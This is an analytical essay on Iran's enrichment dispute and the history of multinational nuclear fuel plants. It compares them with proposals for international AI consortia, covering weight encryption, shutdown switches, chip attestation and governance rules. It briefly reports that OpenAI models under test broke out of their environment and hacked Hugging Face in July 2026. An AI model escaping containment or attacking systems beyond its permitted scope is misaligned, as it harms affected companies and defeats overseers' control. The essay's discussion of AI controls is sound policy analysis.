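The legal argument rests on Article IV of the NPT. According to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, the article grants a right to peaceful nuclear energy that does not explicitly extend to any particular technology, though the treaty is vague on this point. The IAEA's 2005 expert group, Iran and other non-aligned states read the right more broadly. Iran's own claim is weaker than the general one, because the right belongs to states that keep their other obligations, and the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2005 and 2025.

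Iranian officials also reject "zero enrichment" as discriminatory, according to *How the Latest Iran-US Geneva Talks Unfolded* (Ahad, 2026), an account sympathetic to Tehran. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil all enrich uranium and have no nuclear weapons, so a ban on Iranian enrichment would treat Iran differently from members with the same status under the treaty. The usual answer is that the IAEA has never found any of those four in breach.

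Iran's fear of being cut off has some basis, since a government that agrees to supply fuel cannot easily bind its successors. Iran's stake in Eurodif did not secure it any fuel after the 1979 revolution, and in 2018 the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. In May 2026 Iran reportedly offered to send part of its highly enriched uranium abroad, but wanted a guarantee that it would get the material back if the talks failed or the United States later quit the deal (AFP's *Iran laid out counterproposal to US over enriched uranium* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*).

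The industrial argument is that a state with its own plant keeps skilled jobs and stops paying foreign companies. This argument is not very convincing for Iran, which has one nuclear power station, at Bushehr, and buys its fuel from Russia. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, says there is no fuel shortage anywhere in the Middle East, because nuclear programmes there are either too undeveloped to need more fuel or already have suppliers.

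The remaining advantage, which governments rarely mention, is that an enrichment plant shortens the time needed to build a bomb. Neighbours have to plan for that possibility even if the state never builds a bomb. Steve Witkoff, the American envoy who led the talks with Iran in February 2026, thinks Iran wanted this advantage. He told Newsmax (2026) that the United States had offered Iran free fuel for at least ten years, and that the Iranians said they did not need it. In another interview he said they had called the offer "an assault on their dignity", according to JNS's *Witkoff*. He concluded that a state intent on a weapon cannot take its fuel from another country.

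The refusal proves less than Witkoff claims. A government that only feared dependence would also have refused, especially when the offer came from a country that had bombed its enrichment plants eight months earlier. A power reactor also runs for far longer than ten years. Witkoff's reliability is also disputed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* accuses him of misdescribing Iran's positions and its nuclear programme.

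The uranium stock is better evidence. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg enriched to 60 per cent in June 2025, while its reactors use uranium enriched to 20 per cent or less. Gulf and European governments said in June 2026 that they saw no civilian justification for the stock (Massoud, 2026, *Gulf and European states raise concern over Iran's nuclear programme*). Iran may have built it up as a bargaining counter, but it was useful in bargaining only because it brought Iran close to a weapon. It did not protect the country from attack in 2025 or 2026, and it gave the attackers their main justification.

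### A shared plant on Iranian soil

Several outsiders have tried to design a plant that Iran and its opponents could both accept. The best-known early plan came from Geoffrey Forden, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Sir John Thomson, a former British diplomat. They were presenting its technical side by July 2005, according to a list of talks at MIT. They wanted the plant in Iran, whereas Russia's offer later that year would have put it in Russia.

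Arms Control Wonk's *Best Option in a Bad Situation* (2006) sets out their terms:

- Iran would lease all its enrichment equipment and buildings to a multinational partnership, and would promise to enrich and reprocess only through it.
- The partnership would lease centrifuges from Urenco and install them in batches. The first would arrive within a few months and the last seven or more years later, for a total of about 50,000.
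- Until the first batch was running, the partnership would use Iran's own P1 centrifuges, an early type.

An article in The Forward, an American newspaper, proposed what appears to be the same plan, calling it a compromise that met the minimum demands of both sides. Iranian scientists would take part in enrichment in Iran, but the partnership would run every enrichment-related site there on a commercial basis. Thomson later answered two objections in an open letter. He argued that international staff on the premises would make it harder for Iran to use the plant as cover for secret work. If Iran tried to seize the plant, he wrote, the staff would be an obstacle and the black-box machines would be hard to copy.

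The reply about seizure is incomplete because Iran could run the seized machines without needing to copy them. Iran had planned to install about 50,000 centrifuges at its underground plant at Natanz, but a modern Urenco machine does many times the work of a P1, so the proposal would have given Iran far more enrichment capacity than it could have built alone. The proposal needed the consent of all three Almelo governments. Today the suppliers' 2011 rules would also bar the transfer for as long as the IAEA board's case against Iran remains open.

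The 2015 agreement instead left Iran with a national plant under limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *Building on the Iran Deal*, Iran could operate 5,060 first-generation centrifuges at one site for ten years. For 15 years it also had to keep enrichment below 3.67 per cent and its stock of low-enriched uranium under 300 kg. These limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one weapon from about two months to about a year.

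Because the limits in the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement would expire, some of its supporters wanted joint ownership to follow. *After the Deal* (Princeton SPIA, 2015) proposed converting Iran's programme into a multinational one, and the Arms Control Association suggested that Iran install its advanced centrifuges only in a regional plant. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, before either idea was adopted.

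In 2023 Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, and Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian nuclear negotiator, revived the idea of a regional consortium. In the version discussed more recently, according to an article on Mousavian's website, members would divide the components of the enrichment process so that all took part but no member had all of it. A Washington Institute paper on consortium models describes a looser split, with one member mining uranium, another converting it and another making fuel. That looser split does not solve the main problem, because one member would still have to host the centrifuges.

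### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Reports of a regional consortium multiplied after Iran and the United States resumed talks in 2025. Few of the proposals are public, and many reports rely on unnamed officials.

| Date | Reported proposal | Enrichment in Iran? | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Regional consortium enriching to 3.67 per cent, with exports to Arab states, American inspectors and no expiry date | Yes | *New York Times* report; an Iranian deputy minister said there had been no formal talks |
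| February 2026 | Free American fuel for at least ten years | No | Witkoff, on the record |
| February 2026 | Pause of three to five years, then a regional consortium and enrichment to 1.5 per cent | Yes | Four unnamed Iranian officials |
| April 2026 | Consortium with the United States and Saudi Arabia to dilute Iran's enriched uranium | Dilution only | An Iranian deputy speaker |
| November 2026 | Mediators' plan allowing enrichment to 3.67 per cent | Yes | Unnamed sources of the Saudi channel Al Arabiya |

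Accounts of the 2025 idea for a nuclear consortium with Iran differ even on who raised it. The *New York Times* reported that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had proposed it, while his deputy, Majid Takht-Ravanchi, said that Iran had received preliminary suggestions and would study them if they became serious (Shafaq News' *Iran's nuclear consortium idea*). In June 2025 the American press reported a US proposal to let Iran enrich uranium at a low level for a time, but President Trump promptly said he would not allow any enrichment.

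The pause and consortium reported before the war (i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment*) fit other accounts of the February talks. Iran Watch's *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* lists an Arab-Iranian consortium based in Iran among the Iranian ideas. The Arms Control Association had not seen the text of the 26 February proposal, but officials told it that Iran would enrich for planned research reactors after a pause of several years. So it is fairly safe to say that Iran offered a pause and a smaller programme. It is less certain whether Iran formally proposed a consortium, and on what terms.

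The United States wanted Iran to dismantle its three main nuclear sites, hand over its enriched uranium and accept permanent limits. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said in February that Iran must lose its enrichment equipment and infrastructure as well as stop enriching (Mint's *Netanyahu sets red lines for nuclear deal* (2026)). Strikes on Iran began on 28 February.

Since the April 2026 ceasefire, the talks have focused more on the uranium stock, sanctions and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz than on shared ownership. Deputy speaker Ali Nikzad claimed that Iran had agreed to the dilution consortium but the United States had backed out, according to Iran International's *Iran accepted uranium dilution, but US backed out, MP says* (2026). In the same month, Trump claimed that Iran had agreed to let joint teams recover the uranium and take it to the United States, but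 Iran's foreign ministry disputed this.

In June the United States and Iran agreed a memorandum that required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium in return for a sanctions waiver (AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026)). Days earlier, Iran's official news agency had said that the country would insist on its right to enrich in any final agreement (AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US*). The memorandum soon collapsed over the strait.

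Another attempt failed in September. Iran reportedly offered both to dilute its highly enriched uranium and to transfer it to a third party (Harisi 2026, *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock*). Trump said the next day that he had rejected the latest Iranian proposal (Ravid 2026, *Trump says he rejected the latest Iranian proposal*). He then denied a report that he had offered sanctions relief for nuclear concessions, writing "I offered them NOTHING" (Singh 2026, *Trump denies offering Iran sanctions relief for nuclear concessions*).

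On 5 November an unnamed Iranian official said that Tehran had sent a nuclear proposal through Qatar, to be discussed only after Washington met seven demands (Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026)). Four days later Al Arabiya reported that Washington would accept enrichment to 3.67 per cent in Iran. *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) compares this with Trump's earlier positions. In April the White House had called enrichment in Iran a "red line", and in May Trump had been willing to accept a 20-year suspension. If the report is accurate, the US position has changed considerably, but Washington has not confirmed the report. On 1 December a Qatari official was still talking about reviving the negotiations (The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026)).

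### Why the site decides so much

None of these reports gives the partners' shares in a consortium. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, the partners most often named, have no enrichment plants, so unless an outside supplier provided sealed machines, Iran would be the only member that knew how the centrifuges worked. Eurodif had the same structure, but here the host would be the state the arrangement was meant to restrain.

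A plant abroad would reverse the problem. Iran would get fuel only while the host licensed exports and the supply route stayed open, and its own engineers would gradually lose their skills. Under the Washington Institute's model, Iran would pay for shares but get neither the technology nor a site on its territory. This is close to what Iran had in Eurodif and to what Russia offered it in 2005. Iranian negotiators have good reason to expect such an arrangement to end badly for them.

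Size makes a plant in Iran harder to accept. A first-generation Iranian centrifuge does about 1 SWU a year, so the 5,060 machines allowed in 2015 could do about 5,000 SWU a year, roughly what one weapon requires. Refuelling a single large power reactor takes about 110,000 SWU a year. A consortium plant of that size could do the work for a weapon in a few weeks once its operators had rearranged the cascades. A plant small enough to be safe would make fuel for almost no electricity. The 1.5 per cent enrichment reported in February 2026 is too low even for the reactor at Bushehr, which suggests that Iran cared more about the principle of enriching uranium, and about keeping the skills, than about the fuel.

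An article in Responsible Statecraft supports a shared plant in Iran on political grounds. It argues that Gulf partners would gain a view of Iran's programme and some control over it, while Iran would keep enrichment at home and gain a buffer against attack. Expelling the foreign staff would be a public act, so it would also give other governments warning. But a few weeks' warning helps only if those governments are ready to respond in that time, and Gulf states that fear Iranian retaliation for any new strikes might not want their engineers at the site.

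Refusing to allow any plant in Iran doesn't remove the country's capability. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* argues that the attacks of 2025 and 2026 set the programme back but cannot eliminate Iran's ability to build a bomb. Iranian engineers still know how to make centrifuges. Senior figures in Tehran have also discussed leaving the NPT, according to Israel National News' *Iran may resume nuclear negotiations*. Leaving would end most inspections, along with the treaty right that Iran invokes.

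### Brazil keeps its own plant

Brazil shows that a state can insist on national enrichment without a confrontation of this kind. Its navy began developing centrifuges in the late 1970s, mainly to make submarine fuel, and worked outside international inspection. In 1987 the government announced that Brazil could enrich uranium. The 1988 constitution limited nuclear activities to peaceful purposes. Brazil and Argentina set up their joint inspection agency, ABACC, in 1991, and Brazil joined the NPT in 1998.

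Brazil used the navy's centrifuges in a commercial plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro. It put panels around them, and in 2004 it refused to let IAEA inspectors look behind the panels, saying it was protecting its own design. The inspectors needed to see enough to be sure nobody could divert uranium unnoticed. Under a compromise reached late that year, they could examine pipes, valves and connections but not see the centrifuges themselves. The plant opened in 2006.

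Some foreign analysts suspected that the panels hid signs of borrowed technology, and others warned that Iran would ask for the same terms. Still, Brazil kept its secrets and the IAEA got a way to check the plant. Like Iran's, Brazil's programme had begun in secret, but Brazil later let a former rival inspect it and did not stockpile uranium close to weapons grade.

Brazil's enrichment plant has brought only modest independence. By 2022 it could supply about 70 per cent of the enrichment needed by Angra 1, the smaller of the country's two power reactors, so Brazil was still buying most of its enrichment abroad after four decades of work. The plant's value to Brazil lies largely in the technology and in the submarine programme. Naval fuel would fall under special inspection procedures, which Brazil has been negotiating with the IAEA since 2022.

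### Middle powers that want to build AI together

Some advocates of shared AI development object on similar grounds to states receiving the benefits of AI without the capability to develop it. They appeal to sovereignty rather than a treaty right, since no treaty gives states a right to AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) addresses "bridge powers", countries with significant AI talent, data and computing power that are too small to keep up with the leading developers alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the paper, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio is one of its co-authors.

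The blueprint puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at 5 per cent. On these figures, the authors argue, a bridge power acting alone faces a choice between two bad outcomes:

- **Dependency.** It adopts American or Chinese systems. The supplier's state can then copy sensitive data, withhold the best models, cut off service or impose worse terms of trade, and the supplier's values are built into the models.
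- **Weakness.** It limits its use of foreign AI to avoid these risks, and falls behind in productivity, science and military power.

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, reduce the dependency, but the authors do not think they remove it. Licences may restrict military or commercial use, and as models become more dangerous, security agencies will press developers to stop releasing them. The other alternative is to build national champions, but these would duplicate one another's spending and probably still lag behind.

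One paper proposes that bridge powers develop leading models together. Most of the cost of using AI rises with the number of users, but the cost of training a model is the same however many countries share it. The paper projects that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computing cluster for it will cost about $20.6 billion. It warns that the method behind these figures is unreliable. Urenco's founders had a similar motive for working together.

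The group's figure on talent is less persuasive than its argument about cost. The group counts 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. This total includes people who left for American companies years ago, and the plan depends on persuading many of them to return.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who had both been involved in the blueprint, made a related case in *Access is Not Safety*, an August 2026 post from Uppsala University's centre for nuclear disarmament. In June the US government had suspended foreign access to an Anthropic model, and in July OpenAI models under test had broken out of their environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They argue that a state with access to a model can use it but has no say in how the developer trains it, what behaviour the training rewards or how fast the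 work goes. Members of a partnership would have that say over their own models.

Their argument is sound but limited, because a partnership would control only the models it built. It could not have prevented the July attack, which came from an American company's models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also accept that a partnership would not favour safety by default.

The blueprint also acknowledges that Europe has roughly a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States, and it projects a substantial gap through 2030. Distributed training, in which data centres in different countries train the same model together, would let members pool their existing computing power but would not increase the total, and nobody has yet shown that the newer methods work at the largest scale. The blueprint concedes that the chips would come mostly from American companies. Members would no longer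 depend on foreign models, but they would depend on foreign suppliers for new hardware about as much as a black-box operator depends on the maker of its centrifuges.

The blueprint discusses military benefits more openly than governments usually do when discussing enrichment. It says a partnership would strengthen its members' military capabilities and that defence planning should not rely on models a foreign supplier can withdraw.

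The proposal leaves open who would hold the finished models. It assumes for illustration that the partnership would license them to members, but it also lists open release and a central body that runs the models and gives members access. It calls for a few main facilities, fewer than the number of member states, and quicker decisions than consensus allows. If the partnership chose the central body, a small member without a facility would have a vote and guaranteed service, much like a Eurodif shareholder, but it could not run the models by itself if it left.

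## The case for an AI consortium on the nuclear pattern, and the case against the comparison

The partnership of middle powers that Abecassis and colleagues propose would give its members AI models of their own. Other writers would put the most capable models in a single joint project and let everyone else use them, or share what they produce, which is much closer to the idea of a fuel-cycle centre. *International AI Institutions*, a review of the literature, covers 49 proposals for new international bodies on AI. Many writers want an inspectorate like the IAEA, and fewer describe a joint project that would build the models itself. Three plans of that kind are detailed enough to compare with a nuclear plant:

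- Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, dated the paper September 2024 and posted it in July 2025.
- Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.
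- Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a research note that takes Intelsat as its model, the consortium that governments formed in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Its author calls it work in progress.

| | Belfield's partnership | MAGIC | Forethought's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | The United States, its allies and private firms | Member states, under a treaty | Nine founding states, with shares for other states and companies |
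| Host | The United States | A neutral country such as Singapore | Half the computing in the United States, half in other founding states |
| Who may hold the weights | The partnership, and possibly licensed bodies in member states | The consortium alone | Each founder holds part of an encrypted copy |
| What members receive | Use of the models | Scientific results, and later a share of economic gains | Votes, profits and the right to buy advanced chips |
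| What members give up | Control over decisions and, later, perhaps rival projects | All training above a set size | Training above a set size without the project's approval |

### A cluster that ships its models

Belfield estimates that if spending keeps growing as it has, a leading training run in 2030 could need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. Only governments and the very largest companies could pay for that. He suggests that the United States and its allies share the cost, as they did for the F-35 fighter, where a country's access to the technology depended on its contribution.

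The partnership would train its model in a guarded cluster on American soil. Belfield describes two ways to give users access. People in member countries could use the model hosted on the cluster, or the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, which would adapt the model and offer it to local users. He likens sending the weights to a central enrichment plant shipping low-enriched uranium to power stations. An international agency would monitor the licensees, as the IAEA monitors reactor fuel, to stop them from copying the model or retraining it for dangerous uses.

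The nuclear comparison fits a shared computing cluster better than it fits shipping model weights to members. A licensee with the weights could retrain the model for a small fraction of the original training cost, whereas a state with reactor fuel would still need an enrichment plant to turn it into bomb material. The licensee is therefore more like the host of a small enrichment plant than the owner of a power station. Belfield thinks hosted access is more secure, but he expects members to want the weights, partly because local computers respond faster.

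He considers voting by consensus, by simple majority and by financial contribution, and objects that each could produce deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. He expects Washington to make the decisions and consult the allies, who could pull out. An ally would be in roughly the position of a minority shareholder in Eurodif.

The partnership would gain leverage over others by controlling chips. It would buy the newest ones first, perhaps all of them, and pass older ones on to members. Private developers could join or settle for smaller models. A separate Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield models on the NPT, would deny advanced chips to states that refuse inspection. He compares the partnership with projects run by one government or by companies alone, and ranks it first on five of seven criteria, including legitimacy and safety. He ranks it second to a government project on security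 and last on feasibility.

### One permitted developer

Hausenloy and colleagues would give their consortium the kind of monopoly that the Acheson–Lilienthal board wanted for its Atomic Development Authority in 1946. Members would outlaw training runs outside the consortium above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure a run's size. The limit was low even in 2023, because by Belfield's figures GPT-4, that year's leading model, had taken about 20 times as much. Cloud companies would block runs that broke this limit. Members would also track advanced chips and deny them to states that stayed outside the consortium or broke its rules.

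The laboratory would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and promise not to do similar work after leaving. *Taking control* (2023) describes the same institution and adds the task of preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally.

Members would receive results but would not use the models themselves. Under the proposal, the first benefits would probably be medical and scientific discoveries from specialised systems. Once the consortium had checked that these discoveries were safe, it could share them with every member at almost no extra cost. If it later built general systems that it could control, members would share the economic gains. In some versions, it would also lend out computing power remotely.

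The paper sets no voting rules and deliberately leaves aside whether governments would agree to the plan. The ban would be open to every state, but few people would be admitted to the most sensitive research. Most members would therefore give up building advanced AI in exchange for a share of the benefits, without knowing the rules of the body that would distribute them. But the ban would also bind the leading AI powers, and the IAEA's 2005 expert group thought that states without nuclear weapons would accept compulsory multinational enrichment only if it bound the nuclear powers too.

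A monopoly in AI would also give less warning than the one the 1946 board had in mind, under which any national enrichment plant would have been a violation. Under MAGIC, data centres would remain legal and only some of the work there would be forbidden, so inspectors would again have to find out what a lawful building was being used for. Belfield describes a partial remedy, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing else about its work.

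Miotti, who co-wrote the plan, has since asked for something simpler. In 2023 he and his colleagues wrote that their aim was not absolute prohibition. His *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* and *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, both from September 2026, call on governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that could outcompete humanity and that nobody could control. A British bill to do this, introduced by the MP Alex Sobel on 8 September, would also oblige the government to seek an international ban. Other AI work would continue. A ban avoids the problem of who holds the weights, but it also leaves nothing from the banned systems to share.

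### An American majority with locks on it

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes the most detailed rules for an AI consortium. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight would hold 15 per cent between them. The project would reserve 10 per cent for all countries that kept to its rules and sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Companies could buy shares but would not get votes.

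With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States would win every ordinary vote alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include choosing the company that builds the models, deciding what values to train into them, and releasing a model or its weights. The United States could block any of them but would need the support of at least five other founders to pass one.

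France had a similar majority in Eurodif, but Forethought worries more that the host, the United States, might take over the data centres once the project had succeeded. Its plan therefore encrypts the weights and gives each founder a part, so that they can be decrypted only if two-thirds of the founders agree. Leaders of all the founding states would also have switches to shut down the data centres. No enrichment treaty gives the partners a way to shut down a plant that has been seized.

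Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they carried out no unapproved training run above 10²⁷ operations and launched no cyberattacks on members. They could buy access to some of the project's models, and would receive part of the profits and a promise that nobody would use its AI to violate their sovereignty. Outside countries that broke either condition would lose all trade in AI. This is harsher than the Nuclear Suppliers Group's practice, since a country can normally still buy fuel when the group's members refuse it enrichment technology. The Forethought proposal concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and defends it only as feasible.

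Forethought's limit on training is a thousand times higher than the one proposed for MAGIC a little over two years earlier. The plans differ in purpose, but leading models also grew a great deal in between. Both groups expect to adjust their limits, and Hausenloy and colleagues thought MAGIC's would have to fall as developers learned to get more from each computing operation. For decades, low-enriched uranium has meant uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235. Members of a treaty on training runs would have no such fixed line and would have to renegotiate their limit every few years.

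### Which parts correspond

| Nuclear part | AI part | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plant | Computing cluster | Fairly close. Both are large and expensive, but a cluster can switch between permitted and forbidden work in hours |
| Centrifuge | Advanced chip | Fairly close. Few firms can make either, and a buyer can run one without learning how to make it |
| Centrifuge design | Training methods | Partial. People can carry away either secret, but whoever trains a model has to know the methods |
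| Enriched uranium | Model outputs | Weak. Outputs are information, which users can keep, copy and perhaps learn from |
| None | Model weights | No true counterpart |
| Fuel contract | Access agreement | Partial. A provider can end access at once, and sees what the client sends |
| Urenco's Joint Committee | Governing board | Close. Each is a group of governments deciding who gets what |
| Nuclear safeguards | Audits of chips and training runs | Partial. Inspectors can count chips but cannot tell whether someone has copied a model |

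Model weights have no counterpart in the nuclear fuel cycle because they are both a product and a means of production. Training produces them, much as a plant produces enriched uranium, and they then generate the outputs people want, much as a plant does. In the nuclear case the design, the machines and the material are separate, so someone who steals one still has to obtain the others. A thief who has a finished model's weights does not need the cluster or the methods used to train it, and the weights fit on a few portable disks.

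Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing, which undermines the kind of accounting nuclear inspectors rely on. Copying also makes withdrawal harder to manage. A partner that leaves an enrichment venture can hand back its machines and documents, but nobody could be sure that a government had deleted its last copy of a model.

The other rows matter for deciding what to share. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish sharing resources, access and profits, each of which has a nuclear precedent. Russia shared resources when it sold China centrifuge plants, a fuel contract gives access, and members of the Angarsk centre were entitled to dividends. A consortium can share profits and access without transferring model weights. Sharing computing power is riskier, because a state with enough of it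 can train a model or run someone else's. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* proposes combining technology transfer with controls on dangerous capabilities, so its users would have to decide, case by case, which kinds of help the controls should block.

### Three founders and ten clients

Suppose that governments A, B and C can each already train advanced models and decide to pool the work, as Urenco's founders did with centrifuges. Ten other states want to use the results. The founders copy the split between Urenco and the Enrichment Technology Company:

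- A *developer*, which the three governments own in equal shares, devises the training methods and trains the models.
- An *operator*, a separate company, runs a data centre in each founding country and sells access. It runs the models without seeing the weights.
- A *board* of three, one member from each government, controls secrets, sites and clients.

If Abecassis and colleagues are right that a leading cluster will cost about $20.6 billion in 2028, each founder pays nearly $7 billion. Each client pays a yearly fee for 3 per cent of the capacity set aside for running models, and the founders keep 70 per cent. The founders also agree not to train large models outside the consortium.

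| Decision | Who decides | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Moving weights or training methods off the sites, changing the owners, adding a founder | Board | All three votes |
| Starting a very large training run, or putting a new model into service | Board | All three votes |
| Raising the minimum level of security | Board | Any two votes |
| Accepting a client | Board | All three votes |
| Suspending a client for up to 14 days | Board | Any one vote |
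| Suspending a client for longer | Board | All three votes |
| Prices, repairs and staffing | The companies' directors | A simple majority |

Most of this follows the Treaty of Almelo, except that no single government can block a higher minimum level of security. The clients have no vote, but they have contracts and can take disputes to an arbitration panel.

A small team at the developer sees the weights during training, as do a few independent testers, because some safety tests require access to them. The operator's staff see how heavily the machines are loaded and which ones fail. Clients see only the model's answers. Each founding government holds one of three keys, and all three are needed to open the stored copy of the weights. If C left with its key, A and B could not open it and might have to train the model again. Forethought's two-thirds rule would avoid this, but in a group of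 three it would let any two members shut out the third.

Encryption protects the weights only in storage, because a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Sealing the data centres therefore depends on secure enclaves, parts of a chip that keep code and data hidden from whoever operates the machine. Belfield wants advanced chips to have these and a control that lets a chip work only while it keeps receiving signed approval from outside. If A seized its data centre, B and C could withhold approval and the chips would stop working. In theory, this is better protection against breakout than any enrichment plant has. But much of the technology is still at the research stage, and a government that held the chips would have plenty of time to try to defeat it.

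Suppose B suspects that one client, D, is using the model for weapons research, and suspends it. All three data centres stop serving D within minutes. Unlike a power station with fuel in its reactor, D has no stock, and any government service that depended on the model fails the same day. After 14 days D's access resumes unless A and C side with B. If they do, D keeps the documents and software the model has already produced for it, but has no weights, training methods or experienced staff. D can go to arbitration, but B may say its evidence is too secret to show the panel, a weakness the Treaty of Almelo shares.

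D has little to bargain with, since its fee pays for only 3 per cent of capacity. The ten clients together pay for 30 per cent, so they would do better to negotiate as a group before they sign. D could turn to another supplier or run an open model, probably a weaker one, on its own computers.

The founders could also promise clients a reserve, as governments have done with fuel. A fuel bank can give a state enough low-enriched uranium for a reactor without helping it to enrich. But an AI reserve that D could use without the founders' consent would have to include model weights, which the consortium exists to withhold. The founders could instead give an older model to a neutral state to run for refused clients. D would then depend on the neutral state rather than on the governments that had refused it.

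### The critics' case

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI lacks what makes nuclear controls possible. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce, so the governments that supply them can act as a cartel. The closest equivalent in AI is chips, but large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips have reportedly been smuggled into China. Chinese firms also have strong reasons to learn to make chips themselves, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. A trained model is software that people can copy without limit, and companies often profit from spreading it widely.

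Horowitz and Kahn also stress how general AI is. It has thousands of uses, most of them commercial, while nuclear technology has one use that matters above all in world politics. If models slightly behind the leaders, with weights that anyone can download, are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, then few people need the very best models that a consortium would guard. They think AI's value rises gradually with its quality, whereas even one crude bomb changes a country's position. They would rather strengthen the bodies that already set standards in fields such as aviation, telecommunications and medicines.

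Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on the nuclear domain for lessons about AI. Sophia Hatz, who also co-wrote *Access is Not Safety*, collects further objections from other writers:

- Private companies do most AI research, while governments built the first nuclear programmes.
- AI is digital and hard to detect.
- Experts disagree about how dangerous it is.
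- It develops quickly, and nobody knows in which direction.
- Controls run by a club of advanced states can deepen the inequality between members and everyone else, a complaint that many states also make about the nuclear regime.

Some of the works in her review draw discouraging lessons from nuclear history. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will not think an AI plan fair if it does the same. In their account, the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got through the security around the American bomb project. He expects that rivals would stay close behind even an AI laboratory guarded as heavily as Los Alamos.

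The fairness objection applies most strongly to Belfield's and Forethought's plans, under which the United States would make most decisions. Ord's point applies to all three plans, because each assumes that a guarded project can keep its lead.

### The replies

Hatz answers that most of the writers she reviewed do not need AI and nuclear technology to be alike. They use the nuclear record to describe strategic problems precisely, to learn what is unlikely to work, and to show that governments have seriously considered radical plans before. That is a good defence of studying the history, but it does little to justify copying an institution, because a consortium does need the two technologies to be alike in the important respects.

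A better reply is that chips are scarce for much the same reason as enriched uranium. Mines in many countries sell uranium, although Horowitz and Kahn treat nuclear material as naturally hard to get. Few states can enrich uranium, because enrichment depends on machines and skill. Girish Sastry, Belfield and their co-authors argued in 2024 that computing power is the most controllable input to AI, because large clusters are easy to detect, governments can deny someone a chip in a way that they cannot deny an idea, officials can count chips, and a handful of companies make them. Belfield adds that each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making advanced chips have between one and three. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a state that loses access to new ones falls behind even if it keeps its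 old ones.

This answers only part of the objection. Training a leading model takes so many chips that a government would struggle to smuggle enough, but running a single copy takes far fewer. Chip controls are therefore a reasonable barrier to building advanced AI independently but a poor barrier to using stolen weights, so a consortium that relied on them would still have to keep its weights secret. Belfield wrote in 2024 that smuggling was small by most assessments, but Horowitz and Kahn's evidence from 2025 is less reassuring. Belfield also concedes that his proposals would be much weaker if developers found ways to train leading models with much less computing power, or to spread the work over many small sites.

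The proposals cover less of AI than their critics sometimes suggest. MAGIC would leave specialised systems alone, such as those that read medical images, and Belfield's controls would cover only the most advanced chips, about one in 400,000 chips made. Horowitz and Kahn's point about slightly older models is harder to answer. If those models can do nearly everything that matters, a consortium has little to offer its members or withhold from others, so the proposals make sense only if the leading models can do important or dangerous things that older ones cannot. Horowitz and Kahn wrote in June 2025 that AI is "not a weapon at all". That is harder to say of systems like the OpenAI models that broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face a year later.

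The claim that nuclear capability is all or nothing fits bombs better than enrichment plants. Governments judge enrichment plants by degree, chiefly by how soon the owner could make enough material for a weapon. Limits on the size of a computing cluster or a training run are also a matter of degree, although nobody can yet say how much computing power corresponds to a given danger.

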